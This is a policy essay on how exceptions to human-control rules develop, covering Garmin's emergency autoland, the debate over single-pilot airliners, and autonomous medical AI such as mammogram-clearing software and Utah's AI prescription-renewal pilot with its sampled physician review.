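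Garmin did not have to meet the reliability standards that apply to automatic landing in airliners. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight whose crew has collapsed is unlikely to end well. If everyone aboard would otherwise die, a system that worked only nine times in ten would still save most of them, although it would be a serious new danger in an airliner with a healthy crew. American and European regulators largely accepted this argument for an emergency system, but neither they nor Garmin has published which requirements the regulators relaxed.

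The first real emergency did not fit the assumption. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. According to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, both pilots put on oxygen masks and the system activated automatically. The aircraft announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely.

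The pilots were conscious throughout and could have cancelled the automatic landing. The operator said they left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why cabin pressure had failed, and could only leave the system fully on or turn it off entirely. The crew relied on a US rule that lets the pilot in command depart from any other rule as far as an emergency requires.

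### An exception that stretched at its first use

The flight manual limits the system to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may use it, but that pilots may not use it outside an emergency. Neither statement makes clear what healthy pilots should do in an emergency.

The exception therefore covered a new kind of case without anyone rewriting it. The reason is partly technical, since a sensor that detects low cabin pressure can't detect whether the pilots have their masks on. It is also partly legal. A captain's emergency authority includes the power to hand the flying to a machine, so a rule that protects human command also lets the captain depart from the machine's limits.

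The pilots kept command, but the design limited what they could do with it. They could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing. The system cannot break off an approach and try again, and the manual does not mention this. Elan Head, a reporter for The Air Current, thinks that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using the system, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. Garmin is now reviewing some of its assumptions, and the FAA opened an investigation.

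One flight cannot show that the exception is growing. More aircraft do carry the equipment. King Air Magazine counted just over 1,700 after the landing, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported over 2,500 by October, still with only one recorded activation in a real emergency. The approved purpose has not visibly widened. When American and European regulators approved the system for another turboprop in September, Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, again described it as a system for pilot incapacitation.

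Cirrus, which makes small aircraft, has had a similar experience with a parachute that lowers the whole plane. Critics attacked some pilots for using it when they might have landed by hand, but its use is now normal. If pilots start treating automatic landing the same way, the exception will grow through their choices rather than through new rules. That would still be weak evidence about airliners, where a healthy second pilot can normally take over if the other becomes incapacitated, the emergency Garmin designed its system to handle.

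### How the crew shrank from five to two

A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s might have five people in the cockpit. Technology took over their work one post at a time.

| Crew member | Main work | What replaced it | When the post largely disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving messages, often in Morse code | Voice radio that the pilots could use themselves | 1950s |
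| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position | Radio aids and inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel, electrics and cabin pressure | Automatic controls and screens that report faults | From the 1980s |
| Second pilot | Sharing the work, checking the other pilot, taking over | Nothing that regulators accept in a large airliner | Still required |

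Removing the flight engineer caused the biggest fight. From 1948, US rules required one on airliners over 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload assessment, which let manufacturers design jets for two pilots. The Douglas DC-9 and Boeing 737 entered service under the new rule, although union agreements kept a third person in some 737 cockpits.

After the FAA approved a larger DC-9 to fly with two pilots in 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, threatened a national stoppage for March 1981. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member, either on the new DC-9 or on the coming generation of Boeing and Airbus jets. Boeing then converted 767s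 it had already begun building for a crew of three.

The union had been able to write a third crew member into its contracts, but it gave up that power when it agreed to abide by the task force's findings. The Australian airline Ansett still took its first 767s with a flight engineer's station because of its own labour agreement. Since the aircraft was the same in both countries, this is good evidence that institutions can delay the loss of a post. The delay was short, and the engineer's job disappeared in Australia too.

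### Why the second pilot was different

The flight engineer's job disappeared mainly because automatic equipment could take over the engineer's tasks while a second pilot remained as backup. If one pilot collapsed, the other could still land. With only one pilot, the aircraft would have to fly and land itself if that pilot collapsed.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US FAA data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines recorded 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The aircraft and kinds of flying also differed, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of a second pilot alone, but a second pilot can clearly take over when the first is incapacitated.

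The task force in 1981 also had better evidence than exists today for single-pilot airliners. Two-pilot jets had been carrying passengers for about fifteen years, and the task force found no sign that they were less safe than jets with three-person crews. That record existed because the rules had allowed smaller crews on smaller jets, and it supported removing the engineer from larger ones. No large airliner has a comparable record with one pilot.

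The task force also asked a different question from the one European researchers have asked since. In 1981 it asked whether safety justified a third crew member, so an airline could remove one if the evidence was inconclusive. The European researchers asked whether one pilot would be as safe as two, which means the burden of proof is now on those who want the smaller crew, and the second pilot stays unless they can meet it.

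### Who asked for one pilot

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. A small turboprop can therefore carry paying passengers with one pilot under certain conditions, so Europe already has an exception to the two-pilot rule. Rutten and co-authors explain that a main reason for the distinction is the potential number of deaths.

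Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly the cruise, the long middle part of the flight, while the other rested, according to AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030* (2023). EASA calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". It separately considered "single-pilot operations", in which only one pilot is aboard from take-off to landing. At the time, the agency thought it might allow one pilot to fly the cruise by 2027 but ruled out a single pilot for the whole flight before 2030.

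The case for leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise is better than the phrase "single-pilot flight" suggests, because the autopilot does most of the flying and a second pilot is asleep on board. European rules already permit "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* summarises a Reuters report on the manufacturers' arguments that a proper rest area would let the second pilot sleep better, that the lone pilot would meet higher standards of health and experience, and that the change would ease a shortage of pilots. AviTrader reported that only the most advanced types, such as the Airbus A350, would qualify.

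### What the European study tested

EASA commissioned Dutch, German and Italian organisations to study both ideas. The project began in 2021, according to Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the main results. The standard was "an equivalent level of safety" to flying with two pilots.

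The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of experiments in realistic simulators. They studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep in an A320 simulator, and how crews handled normal flights and failures in an A350 simulator. In their design, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and be briefed. The researchers then asked what would change in about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, if one pilot were alone.

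| What a second pilot provides | What the study found | Substitute and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation | Cameras and sensors are less accurate; cabin crew look in only occasionally, and cargo flights may have none |
| Checks decisions | A pilot alone picked an unsuitable airport for a medical diversion; the error came to light when the other pilot returned | Software can check predictable tasks, but not all decisions |
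| Takes over | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking | A fixed waiting period, which pilots found hard to keep to in an emergency |
| Lets a pilot leave the controls | Healthy pilots go just over two hours between toilet breaks, on average | None settled on |

Fatigue looked like the most common danger. Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Loss of cabin pressure was rarer but more urgent. At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

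Some results were more favourable. The lone pilot's workload in ordinary cruise was comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot. But the fire began after the resting pilot had returned to the cockpit, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, a fire that starts while the other pilot is asleep. Because few crews took part, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of performance.

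### Why one pilot for the whole flight is harder

If a lone pilot collapses, there is no second pilot to wake, so the aircraft must be able to take over. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that it would need to abandon or complete a take-off, choose an airport and land there. In practice, it would have to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would then be needed only to decide what to do when something unexpected happened, after hours of monitoring with little to do.

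Garmin's system shows that parts of this are feasible, but the required reliability is hard to achieve. The final report puts the chance of sudden and complete incapacitation among older airline pilots at about one in a million. The Air Current gives the usual target for airliners as no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. If the one-in-a-million figure is a rate per flight hour, the aircraft would have to survive at least 999 of every 1,000 such incapacitations to meet that target, and surviving exactly 999 would leave no allowance for any other cause of disaster.

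Partial incapacitation is a bigger problem because it is much more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, though the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include tiredness. Most of these cases are harmless today, when another pilot can ask whether something is wrong. A machine that took control at every sign of impairment would cause constant false alarms, while one that waited for an unmistakable collapse would miss a pilot who was awake but making poor decisions.

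A ground operator could replace some of the help a second pilot gives. The airline would save little unless each operator watched several flights, and then one operator might face two emergencies at once. Either arrangement would depend on a radio link that attackers might disrupt.

### Not shown to be safe, and not refused

EASA concluded in June 2025 that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate equal safety for one pilot in the cruise, "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference". This is narrower than a finding that one pilot would be unsafe. Airbus and Dassault had proposed the change for aircraft with new equipment, which the study did not test. Rutten, Zon and Roelen write repeatedly that manufacturers had not provided details of their systems, so the three researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work.

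If the burden of proof had been on opponents, the same gaps would have counted in favour of the manufacturers. The study would have given opponents some evidence, such as the tired pilots and the wrongly chosen airport, but no measured rise in accidents, which a few simulator sessions could never have shown. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that catastrophes occur less than once per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without one, which is decades of flying by all the world's jet airliners. Regulators instead rely on engineers' analysis of each component and its backups, so they need the designs.

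EASA postponed the idea of smaller crews without rejecting it. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 that January. It now plans to focus on a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots aboard, and EASA would consider smaller crews only after the equipment had proved beneficial in those flights. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected the lack of regulatory support to keep projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, a set of advanced automation trials, at the research stage for some years.

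This sequence could eventually support either side's case. If the equipment catches what a second pilot catches, manufacturers will have the operating record they lack today. If it often misses things, the second pilot will be there to notice, and the unions will have data to support keeping two pilots. There is also a risk that pilots who trust the new equipment will check each other less, making the second pilot look less useful than before.

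### What one pilot fewer is worth

The savings depend on a different rule, the limit on working hours, which requires very long flights to carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. According to AVweb's summary of the manufacturers' proposal, some of these flights could fly with two.

Suppose a 12-hour flight needs three pilots today and each costs the airline $200 an hour. Dropping one saves $2,400 a flight, or $960,000 a year for an aircraft that makes 400 such flights. But if the limits on working hours don't change, the airline must still send three pilots and saves nothing. Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no sign that EASA intended to relax those limits, so they expected no economic benefit, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and some extra training.

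In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that airlines could save more than $35 billion a year by flying with no pilots at all. In its survey, 54 per cent of people said they were unlikely to board a pilotless flight and only 17 per cent said they were likely to. Passengers' distrust could therefore reduce the saving. The two-pilot rule is also not yet a test of the view that boundaries last where people want a human, because passengers still doubt the machine.

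The commercial pressure to reduce the crew during the cruise alone may therefore be weaker than the manufacturers' interest suggests. It would grow quickly if regulators relaxed the limits on working hours, which exist to prevent fatigue but also indirectly protect the crew-size rule.

### The unions' case and their influence

Pilots have an interest in keeping two jobs in every cockpit, but their safety argument does not depend on it. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, says that two pilots check each other's work and share the load when things go wrong, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated. European researchers with no stake in pilots' jobs identified the same functions and found no adequate substitute for them.

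The unions' own evidence on fatigue both supports and weakens the case for a second pilot. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey for the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, in which 76 per cent of 7,200 pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the past month. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. The figure suggests that leaving one pilot alone for two hours would be dangerous, but also that the second pilot is a less dependable check than the law assumes, as the drift view would predict for the quiet hours of a long flight.

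Unions can also prevent evidence from being gathered, which can be as effective as winning the argument when the other side has the burden of proof. In 2018 American pilots campaigned successfully against a proposal in Congress for research into cargo aircraft with one pilot.

In Europe, pilots' unions could not prevent the research, but they affected how it was done. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, describes the subject as very sensitive, especially among professional associations and unions. EASA had the project stop promoting its website and stay away from public conferences. A final event planned for at least 50 outside participants became a restricted meeting of 28 people. The consultation group included pilots' organisations, but also Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the airlines' association. The unions had no veto over the findings, and nothing in the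 record suggests that they changed the findings.

In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the pilots' campaign with a statement titled *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The federation's member unions had voted in 2024 to oppose any reduction in crews. In the statement, the federation accuses manufacturers and some airlines of presenting cost-cutting as progress.

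EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026 the agency extended its separate concept paper to advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or "not present". The paper means that the agency is working out how to assess such systems before any airline may use them, but it does not allow airliners to fly with fewer pilots.

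### What would show which cause decided it

Today's automation can land an aircraft, but nobody has shown that it can notice a confused pilot or question a bad decision as well as a colleague does. The two-pilot rule has survived partly for this reason. The lack of proof was enough to keep the rule because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to change it, even though the manufacturers' new cockpit had not been tested. The effect of cost is harder to judge because airlines never had a firm offer of lower crew costs.

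Testing the smart cockpit while two pilots are still aboard could help distinguish between the first two causes. Airlines could record every lapse that the equipment catches and every one that only the other pilot catches. If the equipment matched the other pilot for years and EASA then allowed one pilot in the cruise, capability would have been the main obstacle. If EASA kept the rule despite such a record, the standard of proof or political opposition would have to be the reason.

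A change in working-hour limits would provide more evidence about the role of cost. If regulators firmly ruled out longer hours and the manufacturers then dropped their request, saving money was probably the motive. If the manufacturers kept investing, they would have to expect some other gain, such as better-rested crews or a step towards aircraft flown by one pilot for the whole flight.

The clearest evidence would come from two regulators judging the same aircraft and data, one requiring proof that a single pilot is as safe as two and the other requiring opponents to prove that a single pilot is dangerous. If only the second regulator approved single-pilot flight, the burden of proof would explain the difference. Cargo flights would help to isolate the role of passengers. If regulators allowed one pilot on cargo flights first, with the same aircraft and equipment, the rule would remain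 on passenger flights because more people are at risk or because those people want a second pilot.

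## Does an exception for easy cases stay small? Medical diagnosis and prescribing

Aviation regulators have not yet let one pilot fly a large airliner alone, even while cruising, but medical regulators have begun to let software finish some cases without a doctor. They started with cases that look easy, such as a scan with nothing suspicious on it or the renewal of a prescription that a doctor has already written. For everything else, the rules still reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed people.

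But easy cases make up most of the work. Vara, a Berlin company whose software reads mammograms, says around 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, so an exception that grew to cover all of them would leave radiologists with about 3 per cent. Renewals account for roughly 80 per cent of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

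### From marking a region to closing the case

Image-reading software has taken on more of the radiologist's work in stages.

| Kind of tool | What the software does | Who reports the scan | On sale since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a region to look at | A radiologist | Early 2000s |
| Diagnosis | Marks a region and grades how suspicious it is | A radiologist | Mid-2010s |
| Autonomous | Reports some cases by itself | Nobody, for those cases | 2018 |

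The early detection tools raised too many false alarms, according to Vara. The grading tools that followed were better, but a radiologist still read every scan, so neither kind needed an exception.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* dates the first autonomous product to April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A primary care clinic can use it without a clinician interpreting the images. Patients with signs of more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the rest return for another test in a year. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal.

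Vara's European certificate followed in September 2026. It allows the software to report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening of the general population, so a radiologist still reads the mammogram of a woman who has found a lump.

ChestLink and Vara's software can close a case only by declaring it normal. No patient gets a cancer diagnosis from software alone, which may make the exception easier to accept. But the software's serious errors will all be missed diseases, which are the hardest errors to notice. A radiologist looks at every scan the software flags and can correct a false alarm. If the software wrongly clears a scan, the cancer may stay hidden until the patient has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

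The first autonomous product for breast screening came eight years after the first for diabetic eye disease, so an exception in one specialty doesn't always lead quickly to one in another. Vara attributes the delay less to the accuracy of the algorithms than to two problems for which it sells a solution: unpredictable performance outside studies and the legal requirement for human oversight.

### What the Swedish and German studies tested

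The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and both studies compared that practice with a version that used AI.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study; radiologists chose whether to use the software |
| Women | About 106,000 | 463,094, of whom 260,739 had AI-supported readings |
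| Reading with the software | One radiologist for most scans, two for those with the highest risk scores | Two radiologists with AI support |
| Cancers found, with and without the software | 80.5% and 73.8% of all cancers | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 women |
| Any scans read with no radiologist? | No | No |

In MASAI, the software scored each scan for risk, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The percentages in the table are shares of all cancers found at screening or before the next screening was due. Women in the AI group had no more false alarms than the control group. They had 12 per cent fewer cancers between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading work.

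The PRAIM study tested Vara's software at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. When the 119 radiologists used it, they found 17.6 per cent more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But they chose when to use it, so the scans read with it may have differed in other ways from those read without it. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, while Vara's new certificate covers a different use of the software.

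Both studies therefore support keeping the physician and having them use the software, a compromise that the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI rejects. They show that radiologists with software can do better than radiologists without it, but they cannot show how the software would do alone.

To measure how many cancers the software misses that radiologists would catch, researchers could have radiologists read every scan the software clears. Suppose the software clears 60 per cent of scans, and one in 5,000 of those contains a cancer that radiologists would catch. A trial of 100,000 women would include 12 such cancers, compared with roughly 600 that screening would normally find, and a small trial could easily include none.

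In MASAI, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so a person would not always have found a cancer in a cleared scan.

Removing the easy scans could even help radiologists read the rest better. If 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and the software correctly clears 600 of the normal scans, the radiologists have 6 cancers to find among 400 scans. They see a cancer about once every 67 scans instead of every 167, which should make it easier to stay attentive. An open exception might then slow the loss of attention that sets in when people check a long run of normal results.

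### How a site returns to human reading

Vara argues that no study can guarantee how software will perform later, because sites buy new X-ray machines, work in different ways and start to screen other age groups. It therefore built a monitoring system called ATMON, which it credits for the certificate.

ATMON first sets an operating point for each site, a suspicion threshold below which the software treats a scan as clearly normal. Suppose the software scores scans from 0 to 100 and clears those below 20. If a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images and every score falls by five points, the same threshold now clears some scans that used to go to a radiologist. ATMON monitors equipment changes, system faults, shifts in daily performance signals, and how many cancers the site finds and women it recalls. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading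 by radiologists.

If the software starts missing cancers, the number of cancers found can take months to reveal it. A site that screens 1,000 women a month finds about six cancers, and chance alone moves that figure up or down by two or three. If the software began to miss a third of the cancers, the monthly count would fall to about four, which would look like an ordinary month. After six months the site would have found about 24 cancers instead of 36, a gap large enough to be suspicious. Signals such as a change of X-ray machine come faster, but they only show that something has changed, not that the software is missing cancers.

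Returning to full reading also requires radiologists with enough time. If two radiologists read each of 1,000 scans, they do 2,000 readings. If the software clears 600 scans and two radiologists read each of the rest, they do only 800, so returning to full reading would multiply their work by two and a half. A site that had cut its staff to match the lighter load would build up a backlog. The radiologists would also need to have kept their skill at reading normal scans.

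Vara compares its software to an autopilot that gives control back to the pilots when conditions change. But an airliner carries two pilots whether or not the autopilot is working, while the main reason to let software clear mammograms is a shortage of radiologists. The programmes that most need the software are therefore the least able to fall back on radiologists.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, with a person on the loop. But for a single cleared scan, the person is out of the loop, because nobody sees it in time to stop the report. People can supervise only the site as a whole, and ATMON itself switches the site back to full reading. The Next Web reports that the oversight duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so regulators have time to decide whether this supervision is enough.

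### A certificate that nobody has to use

No screening programme is known to have adopted Vara's autonomous mode. The certificate allows programmes to use it, but they must also follow national guidelines, some of which still bar it. Vara does not expect programmes to switch "tomorrow".

If the guidelines change, adoption could be quick. Vara reports that its share of Germany's organised screening programme is more than 50 or more than 60 per cent, depending on the document, with over 250,000 screenings a month. Sites that already use the software to support radiologists could then let it clear scans without buying and installing a new system.

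England is testing a smaller step. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes EDITH, a £10 million trial that is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) says it will test whether software can replace the second of the two human readers. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

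Under that arrangement, one radiologist would still read every scan. But if it works, the next proposal will start from one reader instead of two, and programmes will already have years of data on how the software performs as a reader. This would be an example of Susskind's task encroachment, in which each step is a small change from the one before.

### Who can make exceptions in the United States

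The FDA decides which medical software may go on sale, and the states decide who may practise medicine. Software that makes a decision in place of a doctor may therefore need permission from both.

| Who | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Change which software counts as a medical device, or who may prescribe under federal law | 21st Century Cures Act |
| FDA | Authorise a product, or announce that it won't enforce a rule | IDx-DR; January 2026 guidance |
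| State legislature | Change the licensing law, or let an agency waive it | Utah's 2024 law on AI policy |
| State agency | Waive enforcement for one company for a limited time | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |

Permission from one of these bodies may be useless without permission from the others. For example, if the FDA cleared a product like Vara's, the Mammography Quality Standards Act would still allow only physicians to read mammograms.

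The easiest way for software to avoid FDA review is to keep a professional in the process. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the Cures Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them.

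Software can meet that condition even if the doctors who use it accept every recommendation without examining it, because the condition concerns what the professional is able to do. A company can therefore avoid review by leaving the decision formally with a doctor, while nobody checks how much the doctor contributes.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance widened this route. Under it, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that offers a professional a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. A doctor can simply approve a single recommendation instead of having to choose from a list. The Congressional Research Service cites the updated guidance as part of a "somewhat deregulatory approach".

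Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, has asked the FDA to go further. Companies normally need a new clearance for each new capability. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes an October 2025 petition, filed on Harrison.ai's behalf, that would let a maker with one clearance add related products without applying again, as long as it studied how they performed after sale. The maker would still need evidence for the first product before selling it, but would gather evidence for later ones while hospitals were already using them. This would move much of the burden of proof from the maker to whoever wanted a product withdrawn.

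### A plan that a doctor sets and software carries out

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes medication. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes how patients report their data to an AI agent by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan set by their clinician. The plan might raise the dose by a fixed step, up to a maximum, whenever morning blood sugar stays above a certain level for three days.

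The clinician here makes one general decision in advance, and the software applies it to each day's readings. The division of work is the same with the Pentagon's "fire and forget" missiles. The clinical arrangement keeps medical authority with a licensed person and needs no exception to the licensing law. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to stay within such limits because state laws on the practice of medicine would stop it from making independent treatment decisions.

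But a plan can be broad or narrow. A clinician who sets two doses and a threshold has made nearly all the decisions, while one who tells the software to keep blood sugar within a healthy range by any standard treatment has made very few. Both could be described as setting the plan. If clinicians write broader plans as they trust the software more, the carve-out could erode without a new clearance or a change in the law.

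### Utah's waiver

Utah went further by waiving its licensing rules for one company. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, an AI health company, and in January 2026 the two announced that Doctronic's software would renew prescriptions.

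Normally only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription (Mello, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals and commits the state's licensing division not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, and the office can end it at any time.

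To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with a national database of prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for a doctor, it must refer the case to one. It may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it cannot change a dose.

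Doctronic chose prescription renewals partly because doctors dislike them. Mello describes emailed requests as unpaid work that adds to a crushing administrative load. Abbott's theory of professions suggests that professions tend to lose tasks like this first. But a profession's leaders may defend a task that its members find tedious, as the state's medical board soon did.

### What each phase of review can catch

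The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three steps.

| Phase | Which patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ on the details, but in every version doctors eventually see only a sample of prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, describes a 10 per cent sample in phase two and random sampling in phase three. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) puts the first step at 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

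In phase one, doctors are in the loop because no renewal reaches the pharmacy without their approval. From phase two, they learn of a mistake only after the software has sent the prescription. A pharmacist still dispenses the medicine and can refer a doubtful renewal to a doctor, so a person could still stop it.

How much a sample reveals depends on how many cases the doctors review. Suppose 5 renewals in every 1,000 are wrong. The chance that a review of *n* cases includes at least one wrong renewal is

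1 − 0.995^*n*

| Cases reviewed out of 1,000 | Chance of meeting at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (all) | 99% |
| 100 (10 per cent) | 39% |
| 50 (5 per cent) | 22% |

Doctors may also miss errors in the renewals they review. If they recognise 80 per cent of the wrong renewals they see, the chance that a 10 per cent sample exposes one falls from 39 to 33 per cent. The sample would also do little to reveal a decline in the software's accuracy. If the error rate doubled to 10 in 1,000, a review of 100 cases would still include no errors more than a third of the time.

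A busier service would be more likely to find an error. With 10,000 renewals a month, a 10 per cent sample would contain 1,000 cases and almost certainly include at least one error, which would show that the system has a problem. But it would include only about 5 of the month's 50 wrong renewals, and the other 45 patients would take their medicine without a doctor having seen the mistake.

Phase one also covers too few cases to establish that errors are rare. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If phase two added 1,000 more cases with no errors, that limit would fall to between 2 and 3 in 1,000.

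### The first five months

The state published figures for the first five months in May 2026. They came from Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed every case, and the sample was small. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages would look like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – only a second physician agreed | about 43 |
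| – neither physician agreed | about 22 |
| Software referred the request to a physician | 280 |
| – physician thought this was right | 193 |
| – physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals at first and with 97 per cent after a second opinion. The second opinion could only raise the figure, because the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. Second opinions on the 655 approved cases might have raised new doubts.

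The 22 unresolved renewals are not necessarily mistakes. Physicians who did not agree wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

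These are agreement rates, so they don't show how much the software influenced the physicians. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, partly addresses this by reporting that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. That comparison is useful, but it would be stronger if the second physicians had not known what the software recommended and had not worked for the company.

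Outsiders had raised the last problem before any figures appeared. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's article, noted in March that there was little evidence from before the launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to measure how often physicians agree but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with its second company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement in Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent in the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. If the state counted agreement in the same way for both companies, Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short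 of Legion's requirements.

### A medical board without a veto

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the software went live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine.

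The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting and that the board's role is advisory. It also argues that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. That argument holds only for phase one, because the later phases are meant to reduce that review.

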